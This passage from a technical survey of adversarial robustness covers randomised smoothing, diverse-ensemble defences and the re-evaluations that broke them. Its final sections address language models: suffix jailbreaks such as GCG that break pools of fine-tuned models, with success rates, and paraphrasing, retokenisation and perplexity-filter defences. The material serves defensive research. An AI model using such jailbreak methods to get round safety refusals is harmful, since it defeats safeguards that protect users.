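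Higher resolution improves the guarantee only for l2 budgets. An image twice as wide and twice as high can tolerate about twice the noise, because averaging blocks of four pixels halves the noise. The guaranteed l2 radius can then double, but the square root of the number of pixel values also doubles, so the guarantee per value stays the same.

### Training noisy copies to agree

Since the radius depends on how one-sided the vote is, Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, trained the base classifier to give the same answer on every noisy copy. For each image they draw a few copies x + ηᵢ, usually two, and minimise the average of

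CE( F(x + ηᵢ), y ) + λ · CE( F(x + ηᵢ), F̄(x) )

F is the vector of predicted probabilities and F̄ is its average over the copies. The first term is ordinary training on noisy images. The second is a cross-entropy with the average prediction as its target. If the prediction were the same whatever the noise, one class would get every vote and the radius would be as large as the sample size allows.

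The second term also rewards confidence. If two copies produce (0.9, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.6), which average to (0.65, 0.35), the term is 0.82. It falls to 0.65 if both produce (0.65, 0.35), and to 0.33 if both produce (0.9, 0.1). A KL or squared-difference penalty would be zero in the last two cases. When Jeong and Shin tried those penalties at high strength, the predictions often drifted towards equal probabilities for all classes. TRADES also pulls predictions towards low confidence in this way.

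On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.5, the new term raised certified accuracy from 22.0% to 37.8% at a radius of 1 and from 42.8% to 48.7% at a radius of 0.5, but lowered accuracy with no attack from 65.7% to 59.0%. The trade-off was much better with σ = 0.25, where certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 rose from 42.2% to 57.6% and accuracy with no attack fell by less than a percentage point. The new term increased training time from 4.6 to 8.7 hours. SmoothAdv, which trains the smoothed classifier adversarially, took 23.1 hours and had a slightly smaller average certified radius, 0.717 against 0.737.

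Stability training, an older method that matches the prediction on a noisy copy to the prediction on the clean image, did not improve the average radius. Jeong and Shin explain that it also makes the network perform well on clean images, which uses up capacity even though the smoothed classifier is only given noisy ones. Too strong a consistency term also does harm. At the highest strengths they tried on MNIST digits, the network often had the maximum radius on every image but was no more accurate than guessing.

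Adding the term to SmoothAdv gave the paper's best result at large radii on CIFAR-10, 24.3% certified accuracy at a radius of 1.75. This radius is just large enough to cover the l-infinity budget of 8/255. The RobustBench record is 75%, but it comes from a far larger network trained on more data and is not certified.

### Denoising before the vote

Training on noise is a serious obstacle for anyone who wants to certify an existing classifier. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) puts a network that removes noise in front of it:

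f(x + η) = classifier( denoiser(x + η) )

The certificate still holds because its proof assumes nothing about the base classifier f, so the denoiser and classifier together can serve as f. The method doesn't need access to the classifier's weights, and *Denoised Smoothing* used it to certify commercial image-recognition services. But its specially trained denoisers were not good enough for the combination to match a classifier trained on noise.

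Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the denoiser with a published diffusion model and left both it and the classifier unchanged. They found the diffusion timestep whose noise level matches σ and denoised each copy from there in a single step. The table shows certified accuracy on ImageNet, with accuracy on unaltered images in brackets.

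| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | 49% (67%) | 37% (57%) | 29% (57%) | 19% (44%) | 12% (44%) |
| Jeong and Shin | 48% (54%) | 41% (54%) | 37% (54%) | 25% (41%) | 18% (41%) |
| *Denoised Smoothing* | 33% (60%) | 14% (38%) | 6% (38%) | – | – |
| Carlini and colleagues | 71.1% (82.8%) | 54.3% (77.1%) | 38.1% (77.1%) | 29.5% (60.0%) | 13.1% (60.0%) |

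The first two rows were measured on 500 test images, so differences of two or three points between them may be due to chance. The 71.1% is 14 points above the best earlier result by any method. DiffPure combines the same two kinds of network, but later attacks lowered its figures. Apart from a small sampling error, the certified figures are safe from future attacks. But they cover only small l2 changes and require thousands of votes.

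Part of the gain comes from a better classifier, trained on far more images than the earlier ones. Carlini and colleagues measured this effect only on CIFAR-10, where certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 63.0% with a classifier pretrained on extra data and 55.7% with one trained on CIFAR-10 alone. Briefly training the second classifier on denoised images raised its certified accuracy to 63.8%, so the extra data helps but is not essential.

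Diffusion models also denoise better than networks built for denoising, apparently because they are trained on many noise levels. On CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.5, a classifier reached 60.1% accuracy when the denoiser was trained only on that noise level and 72.3% when it was trained on the full range.

At a radius of 3 the advantage disappears, and an ensemble trained for certification does better, with 23.4%. Under heavy noise, the diffusion model tends to add details that belong to another class. Denoising in many small steps makes this worse because each step adds fresh noise. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) also notes that errors accumulate over the steps. A sampler that adds no fresh noise avoids much of the problem. At σ = 1 it raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy on denoised images from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it ran the diffusion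 model 35 times per noisy copy. Even with one run per copy, the 100,000 votes for a CIFAR-10 certificate take about two minutes on a data-centre graphics card.

*Your Diffusion Model is Secretly a Certifiably Robust Classifier* (2024) uses a diffusion model to choose the class, without a separate classifier. With only 1,000 noise samples per image, this method had higher certified accuracy than earlier methods on ImageNet images reduced to 64 by 64 pixels.

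### Smoothing features

Voting works only when the system picks from a fixed list of classes, but many systems use an encoder, a network that turns an image into a list of features for other programs to use. Kumar and Goldstein's center smoothing (2021) extends the guarantee to any output for which a distance is defined. It returns the centre of a small ball that contains at least half of the outputs for noisy copies of the input, and bounds how far that centre can move under attack. Pautov and colleagues' smoothed embeddings (2022) do something similar for feature lists in one task.

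Xia, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Feature-Space Smoothing*, sought a guarantee that one encoder could carry into several tasks. They add Gaussian noise to the image, scale the features e of each copy to length 1, and average them into smoothed features ē. The guarantee depends on a score between 0 and 1:

S = ½ · ( 1 + average cosine similarity between e(x + η) and e(x) )

For any attacked image x′ within an l2 distance d of x,

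cos( ē(x′), e(x) ) ≥ 2Φ( Φ⁻¹(S) − d/σ ) − 1

provided that the right-hand side is positive. The reasoning is the same as for votes, with S in place of the vote share. If noisy and clean features have an average similarity of 0.9, S is 0.95. With σ = 0.5, the similarity is then guaranteed to stay above 0.75 for attacks of length 0.25, and above 0.48 for attacks of length 0.5.

This fixes the final answer only if the next stage follows a simple enough rule. Suppose that it compares the features with one fixed vector per class and picks the most similar. Let a be the clean image's similarity to the winning vector, b its similarity to a rival vector, and ρ the similarity between those two vectors. The winner stays ahead of that rival as long as the attacked features keep a similarity to the clean ones above

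√( 1 − (a − b)² / (2(1 − ρ)) )

With a = 0.9, b = 0.4 and ρ = 0.5, the threshold is 0.87. In the example above, the guarantee exceeds it only for attacks shorter than about 0.07. The answer is certain only when the guarantee exceeds the threshold for every rival.

Xia and colleagues tested the method on 50 ImageNet classes, adding a small denoiser before existing encoders and a correction network after them. For CLIP, an encoder trained on captioned images, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 72.6%, compared with 73.3% for ordinary vote-based smoothing. The average certified radius was 0.82, although the features were guaranteed to keep a similarity of 0.5 only within an average radius of 0.455. The difference probably comes from the classification layer trained on top of the encoder, whose output is steadier under noise than the features are. Xia and colleagues attribute it to ranking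 being a weaker requirement than staying close to the clean features, but that cannot be the main reason, because with 50 classes the threshold can fall below 0.5 for at most two of them.

Without such a layer, the guarantee was much weaker. When matching photographs with captions, the best encoder was correct on 65.4% of images under light noise, but only 29.2% were certified at a radius of 0.25. Many captions are nearly alike, so a small shift in the features can change which caption is closest.

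No certificate covers the answers of a language model that receives the features, because text generation follows no such rule. In tests on LLaVA-1.5, a language model that accepts images, smoothing raised classification accuracy under one attack from 8.2% to 84.8%. The attacker could change every pixel value by 16/255, which on a 224-by-224 image allows an l2 length of 24, far outside any certified radius, so the result depends on how strong the attack was. In a separate test on CLIP with an l2 budget of 8, the features kept a similarity above 0.5 on 79.8% of images under PGD, but on only 5.4% under the stronger version of PGD that AutoAttack uses.

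### Noise in a latent space

Noise can also go into a representation instead of the image. In *Interpretable but Fragile?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) add Gaussian noise to the latent code z, a list of numbers that an image generator G turns into a picture. They classify the resulting pictures and take the majority of f(G(z + η)). The formula of Cohen and colleagues applies unchanged, but the radius now limits changes to z, so it covers the smooth variations that the generator produces when its code shifts a little. Zhang and colleagues use the method to compare types of classifier under these variations, not as a defence against altered pixels.

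A latent radius of 0.5 does not correspond to any fixed distance in pixels, because the same small step in the latent code may barely change one image and transform another. An attacker who edits pixels directly can also produce images that the generator cannot make from any code, and the certificate does not cover those.

A system that starts from a real image needs an encoder to find the image's latent code, and the attacker can exploit the encoder. Khilji and colleagues point out that a guarantee for the input then requires a proven limit on how far the encoder's output can move when the input changes. If the encoder moves the code at most K times as far as the attacker moves the image, a latent radius of R guarantees an input radius of R/K. With K = 20, a latent radius of 0.5 guarantees an input radius of 0.025.

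## 2019 to 2026: ensembles whose members should fail differently

Randomised smoothing counts many predictions from one network. An ensemble in the usual sense combines predictions from several networks, by averaging their class probabilities or by majority vote. It corrects one member's mistake only when enough of the others classify the same input correctly.

Suppose that three classifiers each fail on 30% of inputs and the majority decides. If their failures are independent, two or more of them fail together on

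3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 21.6%

of inputs. If they always fail together, the ensemble fails on 30% and is no better than one member. Nine independent members would fail on only 9.9%, but nine that fail together would still fail on 30%. An unlucky overlap can even make the ensemble worse than its members. If the three classifiers' failures always came in pairs, the majority would be wrong on 45% of inputs.

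### Why an attack breaks independence

An ensemble's members can fail almost independently on ordinary images, but an attacker can search for changes that fool several members at once, even if such changes are rare. In the white-box setting, the ensemble's average prediction is one differentiable function, so PGD can attack it exactly as it attacks a single network. Suppose a candidate change fools each of three members 30% of the time, independently. One candidate fools a majority 21.6% of the time, but at least one of 20 unrelated candidates does so 99.2% of the time. Following the gradient finds such changes much faster than trying unrelated candidates.

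Members of an ensemble can share an adversarial example even if the directions in which their losses rise fastest are at right angles to each other. Suppose that three members' losses rise equally fast in such directions. To a first approximation, a change halfway between two of the directions raises both losses by 71% (1/√2) as much as a change of the same l2 length aimed at one member. To fool two of the three members, an attacker therefore needs a change only 41% longer than for a single network.

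A black-box attacker who relies on transferability has a harder task, because examples made on a substitute model have to fool most of the ensemble's members without being adjusted to them. A defence can therefore do well against transferred examples but badly against white-box attacks.

The name "ensemble adversarial training" has two meanings. The 2017 method of that name, by Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, trains a single network partly on adversarial examples taken from other, already trained networks. These examples do not depend on the weights being trained, so the network cannot weaken them by masking its own gradients. The other networks are not used after training. Li, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Peers*, use the same name for adversarially training several networks that then predict together.

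### Training members to differ

Networks trained separately on the same data tend to share weaknesses, so most ensemble defences add a loss term that rewards some kind of difference between the networks, though the kind varies by method.

Adaptive diversity promoting, or ADP, acts on the probabilities of the wrong classes. Pang, Xu and colleagues introduced it in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Promoting Ensemble Diversity* (2019). Training minimises

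[ sum over members of CE(fₘ(x), y) ] − α · H(f(x)) − β · Vol²

CE is the cross-entropy, and H is the entropy of the ensemble's combined prediction, which is larger when the probability is spread more evenly across the classes. To compute Vol, the method removes the correct class's probability from each member's prediction, scales the remaining vector to length 1, and measures the volume that the members' vectors span.

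With two members and three classes, the volume is the area of a parallelogram. If both members give the correct class 70%, and one splits the remaining 30% between the wrong classes as 20% and 10% while the other splits it as 10% and 20%, the area is 0.6 and Vol² is 0.36. Both values are 0 when the splits are identical and 1 when each member puts its whole 30% on a different wrong class. The members can therefore disagree about which wrong class is more likely without losing confidence in the correct one. But the reward depends only on predictions for the training images, and it does not limit how those predictions change under attack.

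GAL (2019), by Kariyappa and Qureshi, instead penalises the cosine similarity between the loss gradients of every pair of members at the same image. Attacks follow these gradients, so members with different gradients should have fewer adversarial examples in common. However, the possible gain is limited because three gradients cannot all be more than 120 degrees apart. Even at that angle, a step in the direction halfway between two of them raises both losses, each by half as much as a step of the same length along its own gradient would.

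The gradients of two ensemble members can differ at the original image but align a short distance away. TRS (2021) therefore penalises both the similarity of the gradients and how fast each one changes as the image changes, because gradients that change slowly are more likely to stay different throughout the perturbation budget.

DVERGE (2020) trains each member on the weaknesses of the others. For example, it might slightly alter a photograph of a dog until one member's internal features resemble those of a ship. The image still looks like a dog, and DVERGE trains the other members to label it "dog". Deng and Mu's iGAT (2023) starts from adversarial examples that are hard for the ensemble as a whole and divides them among the members for training. It also penalises each member's worst failures.

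### Three ensembles in the 2020 review

The original evaluation of ADP showed gains under every attack it reported. With five small networks on CIFAR-10, accuracy under PGD rose from 37.4% for an ordinary ensemble to 44.2% with ADP. The l-infinity budget was 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, about a third of the usual 8/255.

Tramèr and colleagues included ADP in their review of thirteen defences and noticed two oddities. The ensemble seemed more robust than a leading adversarially trained network, and PGD did less damage when it started from a random point than when it started from the original image. Both suggested that the attacks had stopped too early. The original attacks took ten steps, each a tenth of the budget, so no pixel value could move further than the budget. A pixel that started at the wrong end of its range could only return to its original value, which probably explains why random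 starts made the attack weaker.

The review then attacked the strongest released ensemble, which had a reported accuracy of 48.4%:

1. Steps three times as long reduced accuracy to 26%.
2. Using 50 steps reduced it to 20%, and 250 steps to 10%.
3. Three random starts per image reduced it to 7%.
4. Adding an attack of a different kind reduced it to 5%. This attack starts from a heavily distorted image that the ensemble already gets wrong, then moves along the boundary between right and wrong answers towards the original.
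5. Repeating that attack on the remaining images reduced accuracy to 0%.

Most of the fall in accuracy came from running PGD properly. ADP had not hidden its gradients. The original paper used many attacks, but they gave little extra assurance because several were close variants of PGD.

A second ensemble in the review used error-correcting codes. Each class has a codeword of zeros and ones, each member predicts one digit, and the system picks the class whose codeword is closest to the members' outputs. If "cat" is 00000 and "dog" is 11100, the output for a cat is still closer to "cat" when one member is wrong. Because each member learns a different division of the classes, the ensemble's developers expected attacks not to transfer between members.

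They had reported 57% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) and nearly 40% at a budget of 0.5. A budget of 0.5 is large enough to turn any image grey, so the attack must have been failing. Tramèr and colleagues traced the failure to a chain of exponentials and logarithms that made the gradients numerically unstable. When they removed those steps and used a different loss, PGD reduced accuracy to below 20%. Targeting each wrong class in turn, with five random starts per class, reduced it to below 5%.

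EMPIR, the third, combines one full-precision network with two whose weights and activations take only a few distinct values. Tramèr and colleagues averaged the three members' probabilities and ran 100 steps of PGD on the average, which reduced accuracy to 1.5% at a perturbation size of 0.031. Accuracy fell this far even though the attack was not well matched to EMPIR's majority vote. It was designed to lower the average confidence of all three members, when fooling two would have been enough.

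The result fits an earlier one. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (He et al., 2017) used attacks designed for each defence to defeat feature squeezing, an ensemble of specialist networks and a set of combined detectors. Adversarial examples made for one defence also often worked on others, so combining different defences did not guarantee that they would fail on different inputs.

### White-box and transfer results

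Later work combined the diversity objectives with adversarial training, which makes each member somewhat robust on its own. Li and colleagues compared several such ensembles on CIFAR-10 under white-box attacks with a perturbation budget of 0.031.

| Training objective, with adversarial training | Clean accuracy | 20-step PGD | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADP | 84.19% | 45.98% | 36.05% |
| GAL | 79.64% | 42.56% | 34.70% |
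| TRS | 80.38% | 45.74% | 39.06% |
| DVERGE | 85.38% | 48.72% | 44.27% |
| Li and colleagues' method, more robust setting | 85.74% | 59.25% | 51.75% |

The first four ensembles are less robust under AutoAttack than the single ResNet-18 networks in the studies of consistency training, which had about 47% accuracy with standard adversarial training. The studies used different training recipes and possibly different network sizes, but nothing in the table suggests that diversity objectives add much to adversarial training. The table's ranking is also hard to interpret because the ADP, GAL and TRS members shared one optimiser, while the DVERGE members each had their own. Li and colleagues argue that sharing an optimiser limits what each member can learn.

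Their own method adds a consistency term that penalises each of the three members, during training, for the squared difference between its predictions on the clean and the attacked image. The penalty grows exponentially with the difference between the probabilities that the other two members assign to the correct class. If one assigns 90% and the other 30%, an exponent setting of 5 multiplies the penalty by e³, or about 20. The third member is likely to decide the outcome in such cases, so the method gives more weight to keeping its predictions stable.

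Adding the new terms to the older ensembles raised accuracy under AutoAttack to 42.97% for ADP, 44.15% for GAL and 45.74% for TRS. These gains of 7 to 9 points are larger than the differences among the three original objectives. They come from making each member steadier on contested images, which is closer to consistency training than to training for diversity.

*Beware the Black-Box* (2020) reasons that if ADP's training stops adversarial examples from transferring between networks, then transfer attacks, which are made on a substitute model, should fail against an ADP ensemble. But diversity objectives only make an ensemble's members differ from each other, so each member can still resemble the attacker's substitute.

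The limited evidence on TRS without adversarial training points that way. In *LOTOS* (2024), by Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny, Sundaram and Chandrasekaran, a TRS ensemble of three ResNet-18 networks kept 30.8% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks made on independently trained networks. An ordinary ensemble kept 30.3% under what appears to be the same attack. With DLA networks, the TRS ensemble kept 31.2% and the ordinary ensemble 26.7%.

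### Smoother members transfer more

A smaller Lipschitz constant makes a network less sensitive to changes in its input, but Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues found that it also makes adversarial examples transfer more easily between members of an ensemble. They trained ensembles of three ResNet-18 networks and limited the spectral norm of each layer. As they lowered the limit, each network became more robust, but a larger share of successful attacks on one member also fooled the others.

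They measured transfer only on images that both networks classified correctly and whose altered version fooled the first network. This keeps ordinary accuracy and the attack's success rate on the first network from directly changing the result. Some selection bias may remain, because an image that can be altered to fool a smooth network is probably near a class boundary, and such images may be easy to push across the boundary in other networks too.

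Their theoretical argument compares the losses of two networks F and G on an example made for F. If both losses have Lipschitz constant L, a change of length ε can move each of them by at most L × ε. The gap between the losses on the altered image is therefore at most

2 · L · ε + (gap on the original image)

A smaller L keeps the two networks closer together, but this bound alone does not show that attacks transfer, because the networks could also be close if neither loss has risen much. The evidence for the effect therefore comes from the experiments. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues suggest that tight limits leave networks less room to differ, so they learn more similar boundaries.

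Their remedy, LOTOS, makes corresponding layers of different members sensitive to different directions. For each pair of layers A and B, it finds the direction that each stretches most and penalises the other layer for stretching that direction too:

max(0, ‖A·v_B‖ − c) + max(0, ‖B·v_A‖ − c)

where v_A and v_B are the most-stretched directions and c is the amount of stretching allowed without penalty. Suppose that A multiplies two coordinates by 1 and 0.2, and B multiplies them by 1 and 0.5. Both stretch the first coordinate most, so with c = 0.8 the penalty is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. If B instead multiplies the coordinates by 0.5 and 1, the penalty is zero, although B has the same spectral norm as before.

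Although a layer has thousands of directions, separating only the top one also affects others, because convolutional layers apply one small filter across the whole image and so respond similarly to similar patterns. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues proved for a simple convolutional layer that suppressing its response to the other layer's top direction also limits its response to the next few. In practice, using 15 directions instead of one lowered the transfer rate by less than a percentage point. Applying the penalty only to the first layer also worked, so an ensemble can mix architectures if all members receive the same image.

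The benefit depends strongly on the number of members. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 under attacks made on independently trained networks.

| Members | One network | Three networks | Nine networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.1% | 16.4% | 17.0% |
| Spectral norms limited to 1 | 26.2% | 26.4% | 27.5% |
| LOTOS | – | 32.2% | 45.1% |

Without LOTOS, using nine networks instead of one added about one percentage point, which shows how little an ensemble helps when its members fail on the same inputs. With LOTOS, going from three networks to nine added 13 points.

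In the main comparison, LOTOS's gain over limiting the spectral norms was much smaller. With three ResNet-18 networks, accuracy under attack was 30.3% for the ordinary ensemble, 35.2% with limited norms and 36.3% with LOTOS, so almost five of the six points gained came from the smoother members. LOTOS added more when combined with TRS. Limiting the norms raised TRS's accuracy under attack from 30.8% to 35.9%, and LOTOS raised it to 41.5%, while clean accuracy fell from 94.4% to 92.7%. On CIFAR-100, the same combination raised accuracy under attack from 12.3% to 20.7% but lowered clean accuracy by six points.

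These results are for transfer attacks, so they do not show how LOTOS would perform against PGD run on the ensemble's average prediction. That attack can combine the different directions in which each member is weak.

Greater transfer of adversarial examples between models can also be useful. In his thesis *Toward Reliable Machine Unlearning* (2025), Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny uses adversarial examples to remove the influence of chosen training data from a model. The method works better when examples made on the original model also fool a model retrained without that data, so it benefits from smoothness, which harms ensembles by increasing transfer.

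### Ensemble everything everywhere

An ensemble can also combine predictions from different layers of one network. *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) reported that an attack on the final prediction often leaves the inner layers largely unaffected. If an attack makes a network classify a dog as a car, the features in its middle layers may still look like those of a dog. The paper's defence uses these inner layers in three steps.

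First, it makes four versions of a CIFAR image, with widths of 32, 16, 8 and 4 pixels, and enlarges the smaller ones back to 32. It adds random noise before and after enlarging, shifts each version by up to three pixels, and slightly changes its contrast and colour. The network receives all four versions as a stack of 12 colour channels instead of the usual three. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the small, constant movements of the human eye.

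Second, a simple classifier on each of several layers scores the classes from that layer's features. Third, a rule called CrossMax combines the scores. An average would let an attacker defeat the ensemble by making one layer extremely confident in a wrong class, and CrossMax is meant to prevent this. Suppose that three layers score three classes as follows:

| | Class one | Class two | Class three |
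|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Layer B | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Layer C | 1 | 6 | 3 |

The average scores are 3.33, 3.67 and 1.33, so averaging picks class two, although two of the three layers prefer class one. CrossMax works differently:

1. Subtract each layer's highest score from all its scores. The rows become (0, −3, −4), (0, −1, −4) and (−5, 0, −3), so no layer gains from having large scores overall.
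2. Subtract each class's highest remaining score from its column. Only class three changes, because its best score is −3. The rows are now (0, −3, −1), (0, −1, −1) and (−5, 0, 0).
3. For each class, take the second-highest score. The results are 0, −1 and −1, so CrossMax picks class one.

Taking the second-highest score prevents a single layer from winning the vote for a class. The released code takes the third-highest. For ensembles of separate networks, Fort and Lakshminarayanan used the median. With ten ordinary ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget of 6/255, they measured 17 times the robust accuracy of a standard ensemble.

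They claimed about 72% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 and 48% on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack at 8/255, without adversarial training. With light adversarial training, they claimed 78% and 51%. The 78% on CIFAR-10 is higher than the 75.28% at the top of RobustBench in July 2026. As further evidence, they found that changing an image to raise a class's score made it look like that class to a person. They proposed that a model with such interpretable attacks should also be robust.

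Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, trained the defence with its official code. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 61.8% on CIFAR-10 and 47.9% on CIFAR-100, in line with the results Fort and Lakshminarayanan had published with the code. The higher figures in Fort and Lakshminarayanan's paper came from larger models and longer training runs that they had not released.

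Two tests indicated that AutoAttack was failing. The first plotted the loss as an image moved towards an adversarial example and at right angles to that direction. The surface was covered in sharp spikes, which mostly disappeared when Zhang and colleagues held the defence's random choices constant. The second replaced the network's last layer with one trained so that every image had a nearby adversarial example. An adequate attack should always have succeeded, but the original attack did so only 60% of the time.

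CrossMax itself also masks gradients. In the example above, lowering layer C's score for class one further would change nothing, because the rule ignores that score. An attack on the full defence gets no gradient from that score, even if lowering it would help later. Zhang and colleagues therefore built their adversarial examples on a copy of the network that averaged the layers' scores, then tested them on the real defence. They also averaged gradients over random draws, as attacks on randomised input transformations do. The table's PGD row is a new attack, separate from AutoAttack, and each of the next three rows builds on the row above. The last row counts an image as broken if either of two complete attacks succeeds.

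| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD with 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| Examples built on the averaging copy | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| Gradients averaged over random draws | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| More draws and a different loss, among other changes | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Best of two attacks | 10.9% | 13.6% |

These figures come from 100 test images, so each has a margin of error of several points, but the falls of 51 and 34 points are far larger than that. The figures apply only to models without adversarial training. The evaluation did not directly test the claims of 78% and 51%, because those concerned adversarially trained models that Fort and Lakshminarayanan had not released. It does show that AutoAttack can greatly overstate the robustness of this design.

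The attacked images also weaken the argument from interpretability. Some successful changes made the image resemble the wrong class, such as a cat altered to look slightly like a dog, but others did not. Zhang and colleagues note that a model can have interpretable gradients, as robust models often do, without being robust.

Fort found an error in the first version of the re-evaluation. The attack ran in several stages, and each stage applied the 8/255 limit to changes from the previous stage's output instead of from the original image, so after ten stages a change could be ten times larger than allowed. For the corrected version, Zhang and colleagues saved the finished images and used a separate program to test them against the original data. The defence kept a little robustness under the corrected attack, so the first version had overstated the defence's weakness, but the main conclusion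 held.

### Certified ensembles

An ensemble can also serve as the base classifier in randomised smoothing, whose certificate holds for any base classifier. Averaging several networks makes the prediction depend less on any one network's output for a particular noise sample, so more of the noisy copies of an input are assigned the same class. If the winning class's share rises from 80% to 90% at σ = 0.5, the certified radius grows from 0.42 to 0.64. The attacker cannot choose the noise, so members that make different mistakes under noise help even against an attacker who knows every network.

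*CEAR* (Sadig, Maleki and colleagues, 2026) trains five networks with different amounts of noise. Each network learns from the probabilities of a separate teacher network at a temperature between 2 and 6, as in defensive distillation. The system combines the five predictions using either a weighted average or the geometric median. The weighted average gives more influence to members with higher certified accuracy on held-out images. The geometric median is the set of probabilities with the smallest total distance to the members' predictions, which limits the effect of outliers.

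On CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.25, certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 was 37% for a single smoothed network, 46% for SWEEN (an earlier weighted ensemble) and 51% for the best version of CEAR, which used the geometric median and the same training noise for every member. Most of the gain over the single network therefore came from using an ensemble at all. At a radius of 1 with σ = 1, the best version of CEAR used the weighted average and varied the noise between members. It reached 20%, compared with 16% for SWEEN and 11% for the single network. Varying the noise thus helped mainly at large radii. Running five networks took about five times as long as running one.

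Sadig and colleagues also reported attack success rates, which are much weaker evidence. At an l-infinity budget of 0.03, attacks succeeded on 46% of CIFAR-10 images against CEAR and 96.56% against the single network. But they designed the attacks on CEAR against one member at a time and then tested them on the ensemble, whereas they designed the attacks on the single network against that network itself. The comparison therefore measures transfer between members, not resistance to an attack on all five. CEAR also adds noise, partly to obscure its gradients, which could weaken such attacks further.

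### Shared vulnerabilities across a pool of models

Success rates for individual models cannot show whether a group of models shares its weaknesses. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026), in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness*, count how many different attacks it takes to break a chosen share of a group. Their measure is

SAR = (fewest altered inputs that together break that share) / (number of models)

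Suppose an attacker wants to break 90% of a pool of ten models. If one altered input breaks six and a second breaks three others, SAR is 0.2. If each of the nine models needs its own input, SAR is 0.9. SAR describes a pool of separate models, but it is also relevant to ensembles, because an input that breaks most members also defeats a majority vote.

Finding the smallest set of inputs exactly is impractical, so Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use a greedy search. They attack all the models at once, set aside those that fail, attack the rest, and repeat until they reach the target. The result is an upper bound on SAR, because a better attack might break more models with each input. As with robust accuracy, a weak attack makes the pool look safer than it is.

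One experiment on MNIST digits compared networks that differed only in their random starting weights, networks that also differed in training data and procedure, and networks that differed in architecture as well. The last group had the highest SAR, most clearly at a small budget of 0.05. Twenty of these varied networks were then trained on images labelled by a single teacher network. This made their failures more alike, so it took markedly fewer attacks to break 85% of them, although the success rate against individual networks hardly changed.

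The same question matters for language models when developers combine several safeguards or when many products depend on models with a common origin. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues fine-tuned a pool of six models, five of them from the Qwen family, and a pool of eight models from five developers. They trained both pools first on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, and then on those of a Claude Opus model. The attacks added text to harmful requests, and an automatic judge decided whether each response was harmful.

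| Average number of attacks needed to break every model | Six models | Eight models |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 3.26 | 5.41 |
| After learning from DeepSeek-R1 | 3.07 | 4.07 |
| After also learning from Claude Opus | 1.73 | 3.82 |

Even before fine-tuning, fewer than four attacks on average broke six models. The two teachers affected the two pools differently, so neither was consistently worse.

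A lower count does not by itself prove that the models' weaknesses became more alike, because if fine-tuning weakens each model's refusals, one attack will break more models even when their weaknesses are unrelated. In a third pool of ten small models, individual robustness fell by 5.3% while SAR at 85% coverage fell by 15.0%. The larger fall in SAR suggests that shared weaknesses contributed, but the two percentages measure different things, so subtracting one from the other does not show how much.

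## 2023 to 2026: altered prompts, layered safeguards and latent training for language models

Most defences for image classifiers have a counterpart for language models. A program can rewrite a prompt before the model processes it, or take a vote among the model's answers to several altered copies of the prompt. Adversarial training can alter the model's representations instead of an image's pixels.

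A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. PGD does not apply directly, because an attacker can only swap or add whole tokens and must search through combinations. There are about 10⁹⁰ ways to add 20 tokens from a list of 32,000. In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) estimated that GCG, a standard search for such additions, takes 100,000 to a million times as much computation as an attack on an image classifier.

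Language models also call for a different limit on the attacker. Allowing only small changes makes sense for images that should still look normal, but nobody inspects most prompts, so attackers gain little by keeping their changes small. Jain and colleagues therefore proposed limiting the attacker's computation, and allowed 513,000 model evaluations in their tests. But a success rate measured under such a limit can rise when someone finds a more efficient search.

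Altering prompts mostly harms ordinary use, because the right answer to an ordinary request can depend on every word, while complying with a harmful request is a failure however the user words it.

### Paraphrasing and retokenisation

In the paraphrasing defence, a second language model rewrites the prompt and the protected model receives only the new version. Ideally, the rewrite keeps the request but loses the exact sequence of tokens that the attack depends on. With ChatGPT as the paraphraser, GCG's success rate on Guanaco-7B, a small open model, fell from 96% to 33%. The same requests succeeded 31% of the time with no attack, so paraphrasing removed nearly all of the attack's effect but could not make the model refuse requests it already answered.

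Retokenisation splits the same text into different tokens. For example, the word "studying" might reach the model as "study" and "ing" instead of as one token. If an attacker has added text optimised as a particular sequence of tokens, the model then receives a different sequence.

Jain and colleagues also tested a perplexity filter, which rejects text to which a language model assigns low probability. It caught almost every GCG prompt, but it also flagged about 6% of ordinary prompts, or 9% when it checked the text in short stretches. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) found in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that a similar filter blocked every prompt with a GCG-style addition but none of 100 attack prompts written in fluent sentences.

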